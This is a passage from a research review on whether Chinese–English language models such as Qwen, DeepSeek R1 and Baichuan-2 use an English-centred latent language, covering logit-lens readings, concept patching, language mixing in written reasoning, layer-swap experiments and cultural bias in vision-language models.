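An English pivot would not by itself explain why the Chinese-trained probe works better on English than the English-trained probe does on Chinese. If Qwen converted Chinese text into English internally, a probe trained on Chinese would be learning from English-like states and should do well on real English, but a probe trained on English should also do well on Chinese. A simpler explanation is that the English-trained probe may rely on set phrases in the English attacks that have no close equivalent in the Chinese copy. Also,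 if the copy left tool names, addresses or code in English, the Chinese-trained probe's training data included some English, whereas the English data contained no Chinese.

One way to check this would be to translate the Chinese copy back into English and test the English-trained probe on the result. If the probe's score also fell to about 0.94 there, the cause would be the translation rather than the language. The two losses also differ by only 0.014, so the comparison would be worth repeating with a different property.

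### When does sharing arise during training?

Researchers can study how a model comes to share features between languages by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) did this in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, using five LLM-jp models of 150 million to 3.7 billion parameters. The models were trained on 950 billion tokens of English and 592 billion of Japanese, a more even mix than Qwen's estimated three to five parts English to one part Chinese. The researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer and checkpoint, on equal amounts of English and Japanese text.

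They called a feature English or Japanese if more than 90% of its strong activations came from that language, and mixed otherwise. A mixed feature could be a shared concept, or it could respond to both languages at random. To separate these cases, they measured how varied the tokens that activate a feature are ($H_{\text{token}}$, an entropy), and how varied they still are after tokens with similar meanings have been grouped together ($H_{\text{semantic}}$):

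$$R = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{semantic}}}{H_{\text{token}}}$$

Suppose "dog" causes 50% of a feature's activations, "cat" 40% and "hat" 10%. Grouping "dog" with "cat" removes most of the variety, and $R$ is about 0.66. If the three words had nothing in common, $R$ would be 0.

At layer 14 of the largest model, training went through three phases:

- Up to about 0.4 billion tokens, most features were mixed but responded to unrelated words.
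- Between 0.4 and 4 billion tokens, features became meaningful within one language. One responded to "give", "gave" and "given", and another to Japanese names of countries.
- After 4 billion tokens, mixed features became more common again, now with a consistent meaning. One responded to "assign", "assigned" and the Japanese 割り当て (assignment).

The model therefore learned the two languages separately and then aligned them, mainly in its middle layers. The late return of mixed features was weaker in the 150-million-parameter model. This may be partly because the autoencoders had 32,768 features regardless of model size. A smaller model has shorter hidden states, so its autoencoder has more features relative to their length and may split one shared concept into an English feature and a Japanese one.

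To test whether the shared features matter, Inaba and colleagues took a checkpoint from about 40 billion tokens into training. As it processed a text, they added a small amount of the finished model's layer-14 representation of the same text, restricted to 5,000 features of one kind. The table gives the resulting perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Features added | English text | Japanese text | Both |
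|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.70 | 25.78 | 22.43 |
| English | 18.53 | 25.64 | 22.28 |
| Japanese | 18.65 | 25.33 | 22.17 |
| Mixed | 18.36 | 25.20 | 21.96 |

Mixed features helped most with both languages, and helped with English more than English features did. They gave the largest combined improvement at eight of the nine combinations of strength and number of features tested. At the ninth, all three kinds made the predictions slightly worse, mixed features least. The gains are small, and the comparison may favour mixed features. If they are active more often than features tied to one language, the researchers were adding more of the finished model's state at each position.

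### Concept patching across checkpoints

*When Meanings Meet* reaches a different conclusion about timing. It applies the patching method of Dumas and colleagues to 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mostly on European languages. Half of the training text was in English for most of the run, and 3–4% was in Chinese. The researchers averaged the states for one noun, such as "mill", over prompts that involved neither English nor the languages of the receiving prompt. They counted a patch as successful only if the model wrote the whole word for "mill" in the right language.

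From the early checkpoints on, this worked about as well as or better than asking the model to translate "mill" directly for most language pairs. The researchers concluded that the model does not form separate spaces for each language long before it forms the shared one.

The two studies probably looked at different stretches of training. EuroLLM was trained on 4 trillion tokens, so if its 26 checkpoints are roughly evenly spaced, the first was saved at around 150 billion. In LLM-jp, the phase in which languages were separate had ended by about 4 billion. EuroLLM could have completed the same phase long before its first checkpoint.

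The experiments also included an English donor, which the work on Llama-2 and Qwen1.5 lacked. This donor was a state taken from prompts in which the model copies an English word. It was the best donor at first when the answer had to be in English, but for answers in Chinese or Russian it did no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes worse. If EuroLLM turned every word into English before translating it, the English donor should have had the advantage.

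This is the most direct evidence so far against a strict English pivot, but it has gaps. A model can copy a word without processing its meaning, so the English donor may have been weaker than one from an English translation prompt. When the answer was in Chinese, the average also included Cantonese, which shares many written words with Mandarin. The Russian results don't have that problem. In favor of an English pivot, EuroLLM translated into both languages most accurately when the prompt gave it the English word, and no patch did better. This could be because it was trained on much more English.

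Native speakers who checked the outputs found that averaging sometimes changed the meaning of the translation. Asked to translate the French word "avocat", EuroLLM wrote "avocado" without the patch and "attorney" with it. This is the majority vote that Dumas and colleagues described, and it explains some of the apparent improvement in translation. Patching was also less reliable for rare nouns. When translating from French or Spanish into English, the model made more mistakes on the rarest nouns with the patch than without it. Languages may therefore share a space for common words but share much less for rare ones. Neither Dumas and colleagues' picturable nouns nor the grammatical features in Llama 3.2 would reveal this in a Chinese–English model.

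## What is known about DeepSeek, and does written reasoning reveal the latent language?

Most of the evidence so far about Chinese–English models comes from Qwen. Studies of hidden states also examine models with DeepSeek in their names, but another company often trained the underlying network. Alongside its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek released six smaller distilled models, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. It made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 networks on R1's outputs. Their vocabularies, and most of what they learned from raw text, come from Alibaba or Meta.

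R1 itself is a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to a few of many parallel sub-networks. At 671 billion parameters, it is expensive to run with access to its hidden states. Three studies show how far researchers got:

- Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, read hidden states only in distilled Qwen models. They stopped at 32 billion parameters because of the computing cost.
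- Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, included the full R1, but only in tests of what it wrote. They used the logit lens on distilled models.
- Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, sent problems to V3-Base, V3 and R1 through an online service and analysed the text that came back.

(The Li and Liu here are not the researchers who studied translation neurons and figures of speech.)

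So none of the three tests the latent language of a network that DeepSeek trained from scratch. To test that, we would need logit lens readings of V3-Base on French-to-English prompts, and patching with Chinese and English donors. Both methods should work on V3 without much change, since it still has a residual stream and an unembedding matrix. Because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, we could also test whether it sends "flower" and 花 to the same experts.

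### Answers that form before the model writes them

Liu and colleagues tested how much a reasoning model works out in its hidden states before it writes anything down. They gave 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages to distilled Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. To keep the reasoning in the language of the question, they started it with a phrase in that language. They then cut the reasoning off after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its sentences, and made the model give a numerical answer immediately.

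A correct answer from a short fragment is only interesting if the fragment doesn't already contain it. Their latent reasoning score takes this into account:

$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\big(1 - g(r)\big)\, dr$$

Here $a(r)$ is the accuracy when the model is given a fraction $r$ of its reasoning, and $g(r)$ is the share of correct answers for which the right number is already visible. If accuracy is 0.6 halfway through and the number is visible in a quarter of the correct cases, that point contributes 0.45. The table gives the results for the 32B model, with accuracy and visibility averaged over all the cut-off points.

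| | English | Chinese | French | Japanese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Answer already visible | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Latent reasoning score | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

Chinese has the second-highest accuracy of the 11 languages, and its accuracy is slightly higher than that of English in the two smaller models. But its latent reasoning score is lower than those of French and Japanese, because the answer becomes visible earlier in Chinese than in any other language.

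This doesn't necessarily mean that the model does less internally in Chinese. Its Chinese reasoning averaged 20.2 sentences, compared with 9.2 in French, so a tenth of the text is about two sentences in Chinese and less than one in French. If the model finds the answer after about the same number of sentences in both languages and uses the rest of the Chinese text to check it, the Chinese score will be lower for reasons unrelated to latent language.

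Without written reasoning, the 32B model gave the right answer on its first attempt to about a fifth of the problems in English, French and Chinese. The model had memorized some of these answers. Liu and colleagues took the problems it could solve without reasoning and changed one number in each. Given ten attempts, it still produced the old answer to 28% of the altered Chinese problems, though about 10% of the changes had left the correct answer the same. When they reworded the Chinese problems without changing the numbers, it solved 91%. The model therefore seems to calculate many of these answers without writing any steps, in Chinese as well as in English. It mostly fails to do this on harder problems, and its latent reasoning score on competition mathematics fell to 0.06 in English and 0.03 in Chinese.

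Little of this seems to come from DeepSeek. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which starts from the same base model but was not trained on R1's outputs, scored even higher on the school problems, at 0.57 in English and 0.50 in Chinese.

### Does the reasoning follow an English-centred path?

Liu and colleagues also used the logit lens to follow the rank of the correct answer through the layers. The rank changed in nearly the same way in all 11 languages, which the researchers took as a sign of a shared mechanism. But the answer was always a numeral, written the same way in every language, so the lens could not have shown whether the model was using English or Chinese words. They also tracked only the answer's first token. Qwen's vocabulary splits numbers into single digits, so for an answer of 18, they tracked the rank of "1".

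Their claim of an English-centred path therefore depends on comparing hidden states. At each cut-off point, they measured the cosine similarity between the state at the last token of the reasoning and the corresponding state for the English version of the problem. Chinese, Russian and the western European languages were closer to English than Japanese or Telugu were. German, for example, was also closer to English than to the average of the other languages.

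A group of similar languages with no centre could produce the same result. Suppose the six languages with the most training text (English, Chinese, German, French, Spanish and Russian) all have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.7 to the other five. A German state then has a similarity of 0.9 to English. Its average similarity to the nine languages other than German and English is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.9 + 5 \times 0.7}{9} \approx 0.79$$

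The researchers used English as the reference language, which makes it look special. Chinese would look just as special if they had used it instead, but they didn't try this. It would be more useful to test whether German and French states are closer to English states than to Chinese ones on the same problems.

Comparing solved and failed problems doesn't support the English-centred account much either. If the model had to pass through English-like states to solve a German problem, its states should be clearly closer to English for solved problems than for failed ones. Liu and colleagues found little difference for the languages with the most training text. They interpret this to mean that the model follows a stable English-aligned path whether or not it succeeds. It could also mean that closeness to English reflects how much text the model has seen in a language, and has little to do with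 how it solves the problem. For Thai, the solved problems were closer to English, but a model that understands a Thai question well would probably represent it more like the same question in any language it understands well, including English.

### DeepSeek's attempt to keep R1 in one language

Reasoning models sometimes switch language partway through their written reasoning, but this does not necessarily reveal their latent language. DeepSeek saw this switching in R1-Zero, an early version of R1 trained from V3-Base by rewarding correct answers, without examples of good reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report, attributes the mixing to V3-Base's training on multiple languages, "especially English and Chinese".

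To make R1 more readable, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of worked examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included reasoning from R1-Zero that human annotators had corrected. DeepSeek then returned to reinforcement learning with an additional reward for keeping to one language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the company's finding that this reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance".

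Other researchers have cited that result as a hint that mixing languages helps a model reason. The evidence is weak because adding any second goal to training can reduce accuracy on the first. A reward for short sentences might have had the same effect.

Li and colleagues measured language mixing on 500 mathematics problems, each in a Chinese and an English version. They ignored formulas and counted every switch between Chinese and English words.

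| Model | Chinese problems with a switch | Share of tokens in English | English problems with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8% | 0.23% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 4.28% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 0.38% | 0.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 23.6% | 0.31% | 0.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.2% | 0.24% | 0.0% |

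The share of English tokens is for the Chinese problems. QwQ-32B-Preview is an early reasoning model that Alibaba built on Qwen2.5.

R1 switched in more problems than R1-Zero, which seems to contradict DeepSeek's account. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the most probable next token. But R1-Zero wrote more than twice as large a share of its tokens in English. It switched rarely but stayed in English for longer than R1 did. A reward for language consistency could produce that difference if it discouraged long English passages more than single English words.

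One distilled model started as Llama and the other as Qwen, which had very different amounts of Chinese in their training. Yet the two distilled models switched languages in almost the same share of problems, and nearly as often as R1. The simplest explanation is that they learned this habit from R1's text. Wang and colleagues found more evidence for this in logic puzzles. They identified the language of each line of reasoning and used entropy to measure how mixed the languages were. Averaged over six question languages, the entropy was 0.07 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 0.23 for the model DeepSeek distilled from it. On Arabic puzzles, the distilled model mixed Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. This Chinese probably comes from R1's writing style, not from a Chinese latent language in Llama, which is English-dominant.

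### When and why do models switch?

Chinese and English are not symmetrical here. In the mathematics problems, the models often moved from Chinese to English and almost never the other way. Li and colleagues conclude that English is QwQ's preferred language for reasoning. Their examples of its switches suggest several more specific causes:

- QwQ used "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about division by zero. The English word is one token, and each of the two Chinese alternatives is two.
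- It used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity" and "polynomial long division".
- It used set phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer", which it may have picked up from English examples during fine-tuning.
- When stuck on a problem, it sometimes changed to English completely, and often still failed to solve it.

The first three switches could occur in a model that works in a language-neutral space. If a state represents the idea of an undefined expression and words for it are available in both languages, the model may output the shorter or more familiar one. An English pivot would also produce these switches, so they don't show which of the two the model uses. The complete changes are more suggestive, but difficult problems also have longer reasoning, and therefore more opportunities to switch.

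Wang and colleagues found that models kept mostly to the question's language when it was English or Chinese. When the question was in Arabic, French, Hindi or Japanese, their reasoning often contained English, Chinese or both, but the final answer was usually in the question's language. Mixing also increased with difficulty. In the distilled Llama-70B, its entropy rose from 0.11 for elementary mathematics to 0.39 for college mathematics. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models use English, and to a lesser extent Chinese, as internal pivots.

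However, entropy can't distinguish a complete switch to another language from no switch at all. A model that reasoned entirely in English about every Japanese question would have an entropy of zero, the same as one that reasoned entirely in Japanese. The full R1 had an entropy of 0.01 for Japanese puzzles and 0.48 for French ones, but we can't tell from these values alone which language it used for the Japanese puzzles.

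Wang and colleagues also compared the written reasoning with lens readings. When the distilled Llama-70B worked on Hindi puzzles, the top token was mostly in Latin script until the final layers, where Hindi script appeared. As the puzzles became harder, Latin script increased both inside the model and in its written reasoning. The correlations for Hindi and Arabic in three distilled models ranged from 0.72 to nearly 1.

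These correlations are based on only seven levels of difficulty, and two quantities that both rise steadily will correlate strongly whether or not one causes the other. Some agreement is also automatic wherever the model is about to write English. The correlations leave out Chinese, so they provide no evidence about whether written Chinese matches Chinese inside the model.

### Does mixing the languages help?

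Li and colleagues tested this in QwQ-32B-Preview by blocking every English word in its reasoning about Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on the 500 mathematics problems. But restricting the model to Chinese improved its performance on fill-in problems from the Chinese university entrance examination.

The loss on the first set doesn't show that QwQ needs English to reason, because blocking a word the model is about to write forces it onto a less probable continuation, which could harm the reasoning in any language. The gain on the examination problems is harder to explain if the model has to work in English. QwQ's training data probably included many such problems in Chinese, and the best language for a task may be the one in which similar problems appeared.

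They also trained a small network on QwQ's hidden states to predict whether a particular switch would help. Letting it block or force switches raised accuracy by 1.62 points on the mathematics problems and 2.92 on the examination problems, though with standard deviations of 1.01 and 2.12 over five divisions of the data. On the examination problems, about two-thirds of its interventions favoured English even though Chinese worked better overall, which suggests that neither language is best at every step.

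### What happens when the researcher chooses the language?

To remove the model's own language preference from the comparison, Wang and colleagues restricted its reasoning to a chosen script by blocking all other tokens. For Hindi puzzles, reasoning in Latin script improved accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to the unrestricted model. For Chinese puzzles, reasoning in Chinese characters worked about as well as unrestricted reasoning, and Latin script made results worse. If the distilled models could only solve problems in English, Chinese puzzles should have benefited from English reasoning too.

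Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used gentler methods on general-knowledge questions. They either asked the model to reason in the question's language or started its reasoning with a phrase in that language. The second method was much more effective, but it sometimes reduced accuracy. The distilled Qwen-32B's accuracy fell from 77% to 73% on Portuguese questions and from 54% to 49% on Bengali ones, but rose from 74% to 75% on Chinese ones.

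The Chinese result is less reassuring than it looks, because the opening phrase hardly changed the model's reasoning language and so there was little change that could have affected accuracy. When merely asked to reason in Chinese, the model already did so in 88% of its sentences, and with the phrase the share was 85%. When merely asked to reason in Portuguese, it did so in only 8% of its sentences, so the phrase changed its reasoning language almost completely.

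Findings also differ on whether Qwen reasons as well in Chinese as in English. When Takase and Honda used worked examples in Chinese or English, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did better with Chinese reasoning, and Qwen3-32B did nearly equally well with either. But Zhao and colleagues report 80% for Qwen3-32B in English and 74% in Chinese. The difference may come from the questions. Takase and Honda averaged over questions in eleven languages and changed only the language of the reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues changed the language of both the questions and the reasoning. When Takase and Honda compared question languages, both models scored about six points lower on Chinese questions than on English ones.

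Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, make it possible to separate the two effects. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on about 10 billion tokens of reasoning each. One copy learned to reason in Chinese about Chinese questions, another in English about Chinese questions, and a third in English about English questions. Their average scores on five sets of mathematics, science, knowledge and programming tests were:

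| | Chinese questions | English questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in Chinese | 70.8% | 74.5% |
| Reasoning in English | 73.9% | 77.0% |

Changing the question from Chinese to English adds 3.1 to 3.7 points, and changing the reasoning from Chinese to English adds 2.5 to 3.1. The language of the question matters at least as much as the language of the reasoning. The copy of the model that reasoned in Chinese scored slightly higher on English questions than the copy that reasoned in English scored on Chinese questions. Some of the loss on Chinese questions could come from translation errors, since the tests were originally written in English.

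### Separate regions for each reasoning language

Hidden states also differ with the language a model is made to reason in. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B reason about the same English questions in 15 languages. For each language, they averaged the hidden states over all reasoning tokens and questions. The averages for different languages were separate at all the layers they plotted, including the middle ones. Chinese, French, Spanish and German were among the closest to English.

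This seems to conflict with a shared concept space, but the averaging removes most of the evidence for one. If a state is the sum of a meaning and a part that depends on the language, and the questions are the same in every language, then the average meaning should be roughly the same too:

$$\bar h_{\text{zh}} - \bar h_{\text{en}} \approx (\bar z_C + z_{\text{zh}}) - (\bar z_C + z_{\text{en}}) = z_{\text{zh}} - z_{\text{en}}$$

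The remainder is the part that depends on the language. Xu and Zhang therefore show that this part exists throughout the model, which we would expect if the model has to continue in Chinese or English for thousands of tokens. Their result is compatible with a language-neutral representation of the meaning alongside it. It doesn't support the idea that Qwen turns Chinese reasoning into ordinary English states in its middle layers, since the states from Chinese and English reasoning should then have been hard to separate there. However, the plots use a different scale for each layer, so a visible gap may be small in absolute terms.

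### Swapping layers in a Chinese Qwen3-8B

Lasbordes and colleagues ran a layer-swap experiment, which changes the network itself. They used separate copies of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to reason in English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. For each copy, they calculated how fine-tuning had changed the weights of every layer, then compared these changes between languages. The changes had little in common in the early and late layers, but their cosine similarity was about 0.6 in layers 13 to 22 (of 36, numbered from 0). They concluded that the middle layers contain a largely language-independent core for reasoning.

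All the training texts were translations of the same English material, so some similarity was likely. That doesn't explain why the similarity was concentrated in the middle layers, because every layer was trained on the same texts.

If the core is shared, layers from one language's model should work in another's. The researchers replaced layers 13 to 22 of the French model with those of the English model. The modified model still reasoned in French, and its average score rose from 72.4% to 74.7%. When they instead replaced a section closer to the output, the model stopped reasoning in French.

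Replacing the same ten layers for Chinese caused about 60% of the reasoning texts to switch to English partway through. Replacing only layers 13 to 20 kept the reasoning in Chinese, but raised the score only from 70.8% to 71.6%. Lasbordes and colleagues suggest that the model settles on its output language at a slightly earlier layer for Chinese than for French.

The two versions differ only in layers 21 and 22, so those layers must help keep the reasoning in Chinese. In the English model, fine-tuning adjusted those layers only for writing English. Putting them into the Chinese model may remove some of the push towards Chinese words, add a push towards English ones, or both.

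The push can be very small. The texts turned into English partway through, so the altered model still chose Chinese words most of the time. Reasoning texts are long (the Chinese training examples averaged about 10,900 tokens), and once a model has written some English, the English text makes further English more likely. Suppose each token has a probability $p$ of starting a permanent change to English. For 60% of texts of 10,000 tokens to change,

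$$1 - (1 - p)^{10{,}000} = 0.6 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.00009$$

or about one token in 11,000. A slight increase in the probability of English words could therefore look like a failure of the whole language-setting mechanism.

This also suggests another explanation for the difference between French and Chinese. Qwen may be more likely to switch to English from Chinese than from French, as QwQ often did in Chinese mathematics. The same small disturbance would then cause many more changes in Chinese, even if the model determined the output language at the same layers in both cases. Swapping layer 21 and layer 22 separately, and measuring the probability of English words at each token, would help distinguish the two explanations.

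The swap also seems to favour English in another way. The French model's score didn't improve when Lasbordes and colleagues gave it the middle layers of the Chinese or German model instead. They suggest that Qwen's middle layers already lean towards English, which makes English reasoning easier to build on top of them. But the English model also learned from the original texts, while the others learned from translations that another language model had made in short sections. Its middle layers could be better simply because its training text was cleaner. Training an English model on text translated into another language and back would test this.

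### From the written language to the latent one

A model's written language can change while its apparent latent language stays the same, as happened when Tamo and colleagues retrained the last two layers of Qwen3-32B. Written reasoning also omits some of the computation. The distilled Qwen models could solve some problems before writing anything, and the text can't show what form that computation took.

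Written reasoning also affects the model's later computation, because each token becomes input for the next step. Making a model reason in Chinese therefore gives it Chinese text to process. Any resulting change in accuracy reflects how well the model can use that text, which depends on its training in Chinese as well as its latent language.

Written reasoning could still provide better places to apply a lens. Just before a model writes the result of a calculation, its next token is a numeral, which is the same in Chinese and English, so any words the lens shows in the middle layers there can't be an early view of the next token. Researchers could run the same problem with Chinese and with English reasoning and compare the readings at that position. If English words appeared in both, the model would have a bias towards English that doesn't depend on what it is writing. If the words matched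 the reasoning language, the lens would mostly be picking up the surrounding text.

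## Does the latent language change what a model answers?

A lean towards English in a model's middle layers matters to users only if it changes the model's answers. Lim and colleagues made Qwen2.5-3B more accurate by steering its hidden states towards English, so changing these states can change the answers. But this doesn't show whether the lean a model already has affects its answers. Answers can also differ between Chinese and English because the model's training data differed between the two languages, or because its developers fine-tuned it differently in each.

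### Does keeping to one latent language help?

Researchers at NAIST in Japan and several other institutions expected a model to answer more accurately when it keeps to one latent language from layer to layer. In *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025), they used the logit lens and a language identifier to estimate the probability $P_j(v)$ of each language $v$ at each layer $j$, for the second half of the layers. They then calculated a consistency score for each language:

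$$S(v) = \frac{\sum_j \big(P_j(v) + P_{j+1}(v)\big)\, D_j}{\sum_j \big(P_j(v) + P_{j+1}(v)\big)}$$

Here $D_j$ is the KL divergence between the lens's predictions at layers $j$ and $j+1$, which measures how much the prediction changes. Both sums include only the steps after which another language leads. Suppose English has two such steps. In the first, its probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and $D_j$ is 0.2. In the second, it falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and $D_j$ is 0.05. The score is then (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05) / 1.3, or about 0.15. The language with the lowest score counts as the latent language, and a low score means high consistency.

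Because $D_j$ covers the whole vocabulary, a change from one Chinese word to an unrelated one raises it as much as a change of language might. If English leads at every layer, both sums in the score's formula are empty and the result is 0/0. The researchers presumably count this as 0, which may be why Qwen2.5 scores exactly 0.00 in many of the translation settings.

The study tested versions of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and LLM-jp-3 with 1 to 1.8 billion parameters on two tasks: translating single words between English and either Chinese or Japanese, and answering short questions about geography and culture in one of the three languages, such as what the capital of China is. To disturb the latent language, it put long texts about the culture and history of Japan, China or the United States before the question, with an instruction to behave like someone from that country. The texts filled between 20%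 and 100% of the model's maximum input.

If consistency helps, accuracy should fall as the score rises, giving a negative correlation. The results went both ways:

| Model and task | Japanese texts | English texts | Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-3, English to Chinese | −1.00 | −0.59 | −0.85 |
| Qwen2.5, questions in English | −0.94 | −0.25 | −0.87 |
| Gemma 3, questions in English | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

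Each correlation comes from only five points, so it needs to be beyond about ±0.88 to be statistically significant. In the Qwen2.5 row, every consistency score is 0.09 or 0.10, so there is almost no variation to correlate. Even the strong negative correlations could have another cause, since longer texts may both make the question harder and change the lens readings. Gemma's accuracy fell from 31% to 19% as the Japanese texts got longer, although its consistency hardly changed.

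The researchers concluded that a model doesn't always need to keep to one latent language, because its last layers adapt to the target language anyway. This fits the finding that retraining two late layers was enough to change Qwen3-32B's output language. But the researchers didn't test their explanation by intervening on the late layers, so it is only a plausible inference.

Their appendix has a more useful comparison for Chinese–English models, in which Qwen2.5-3B translated Chinese and Japanese words into English in 18 settings. By the researchers' score, its latent language was English in six settings, where its accuracy averaged 87%, and Chinese in the other twelve, where it averaged 86%. If these labels reflect a real difference in the hidden states, that difference had almost no effect on the answers. The labels may mean little, though, because all the scores are between 0.04 and 0.06,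 and a language identifier can easily mistake a Japanese word for a Chinese one.

Nothing similar is possible in the other direction, because Qwen2.5-3B got at most 4% right when the answer had to be in Chinese or Japanese. The model can certainly write the Chinese for "flower", so the low accuracy is probably due to the prompt format or the scoring.

### Do images look different to a model trained on Chinese?

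A latent language could also affect judgments that have no single right answer. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, tested this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They built these models by connecting an image encoder to Llama-2-7B-Chat or Baichuan2-7B-Chat. Both language models have 32 layers and were trained on about two trillion tokens, but Baichuan2's training data included far more Chinese. For each language model, they trained three versions, with image captions in English, Chinese, or half in each language.

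They measured Western bias as a model's score on Western examples divided by its score on East Asian ones, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. Three tasks supplied the examples: naming household objects, answering questions about photographs, and naming the emotion that a painting evokes. In the third, the same paintings have labels from English-speaking and Chinese-speaking annotators, who sometimes disagree. These are the results for the paintings:

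| Language model | Captions in training | Prompt | Score on English speakers' labels | Score on Chinese speakers' labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | English | English | 29.2% | 13.3% | 2.20 |
| Llama-2 | Chinese | Chinese | 23.3% | 12.8% | 1.82 |
| Baichuan-2 | English | English | 29.1% | 14.7% | 1.98 |
| Baichuan-2 | Chinese | Chinese | 36.7% | 31.8% | 1.16 |
| Llama-2 | Both | English | 24.5% | 9.2% | 2.65 |
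| Llama-2 | Both | Chinese | 24.0% | 17.1% | 1.40 |
| Baichuan-2 | Both | English | 21.9% | 6.5% | 3.39 |
| Baichuan-2 | Both | Chinese | 26.7% | 22.7% | 1.18 |

Baichuan-2 matches the Chinese annotators much better when the prompt is in Chinese. With Chinese captions, it scores 31.8%, against 12.8% for Llama-2. On questions about photographs with Chinese prompts, Baichuan-2 also has a lower ratio than Llama-2 (1.17 against 1.50), but the two don't differ significantly in naming household objects.

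Ananthram and colleagues also report that more Chinese in pretraining reduces bias on the paintings even when the prompt is in English. If so, a user who never writes Chinese would get different answers from a model trained on a lot of it. But the result depends on the language of the captions. With English captions, Baichuan-2 is less biased than Llama-2 (1.98 against 2.20), but with captions in both languages it is more biased (3.39 against 2.65).

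The ratio can be misleading too. When Llama-2 went from English captions and prompts to Chinese ones, its ratio fell from 2.20 to 1.82, but its score on the Chinese labels also fell slightly. It merely got worse at the English ones. The same happened with Qwen-VL, an early Chinese–English vision model that the researchers tested as released. When they asked about photographs in Chinese instead of English, its score fell from 62.1% to 59.2% on Chinese images and from 76.2% to 63.2% on Western ones. Its ratio improved from 1.23 to 1.07, but no user would have been better off. (The Chinese questions were machine translations, which may explain some of the loss.)

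### English and Chinese tokens inside the image models

To connect these scores to the latent language, Ananthram and colleagues applied the logit lens while the models processed paintings that evoked opposite feelings in the two groups of annotators. At each layer, they counted the English and Chinese tokens with a probability above 40%.

| Model | English tokens at layer 26 | Chinese tokens at layer 26 |
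|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, trained and prompted in Chinese | 46,590 | 0 |
| Baichuan-2, trained and prompted in English | 46,871 | 1 |
| Baichuan-2, trained and prompted in Chinese | 17,342 | 10,140 |

They take this as support for the view that Llama-2 works in English, and suggest that Baichuan-2 gives more Chinese answers because it uses Chinese associations. The counts are consistent with the scores. But even at the last layer, the Llama-2 version that writes fluent Chinese produced 51,387 English tokens and 135 Chinese ones, so most of the counts can't reflect the words the model was about to write. The counts may also miss some Chinese, because Llama-2's vocabulary represents many characters as separate bytes.

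Baichuan-2 showed more English than Chinese at every layer where the lens returned any tokens, even with Chinese prompts. Wu and colleagues had found that its middle layers were closer to Chinese, even for English text. Training the image models on captions could have caused this difference, or the 40% threshold could have removed many weaker Chinese readings.

The researchers also compared the decoded words with the reasons annotators gave for their labels. At layer 26, Baichuan-2's words were 1.21 times as similar to the English reasons as to the Chinese ones when everything was in English, and 1.23 times when everything was in Chinese. The figures for Llama-2 were 1.36 and 1.32. So Baichuan-2 seems somewhat closer than Llama-2 to the Chinese annotators' point of view, even where the lens shows almost no Chinese words. A shared concept space would allow this, because a concept could include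 associations learned from Chinese text and still lie nearest to an English word.

None of this shows that the latent language causes the difference in bias. Training on a larger share of Chinese text puts more Chinese words near a model's hidden states, but it also exposes the model to more descriptions of how Chinese speakers react to things. Those descriptions alone could explain the scores. Baichuan-2 and Llama-2 also differ in their vocabularies and fine-tuning.

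These models date from 2023, and later papers take different approaches. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares English with Japanese and reports that both model size and output language affect how a model describes images. *ChinaHeritaQA* (2026) provides questions about pictures of World Heritage sites in China and would make a good test for current Qwen vision models. For text, *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) reports that cultural bias persists when the prompt is in Chinese.

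### Telling a model to think in Chinese

Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, collected 1,060 factual multiple-choice questions about Chinese history, food, medicine and similar subjects. They asked each question in Chinese and in a machine translation into English, then repeated both versions with an instruction to think in the other language but answer in the language of the question.

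| Model | Chinese question | Same, told to think in English | English question | Same, told to think in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 60.5% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9% | 63.7% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.7% | 57.4% | 52.8% | 53.1% |
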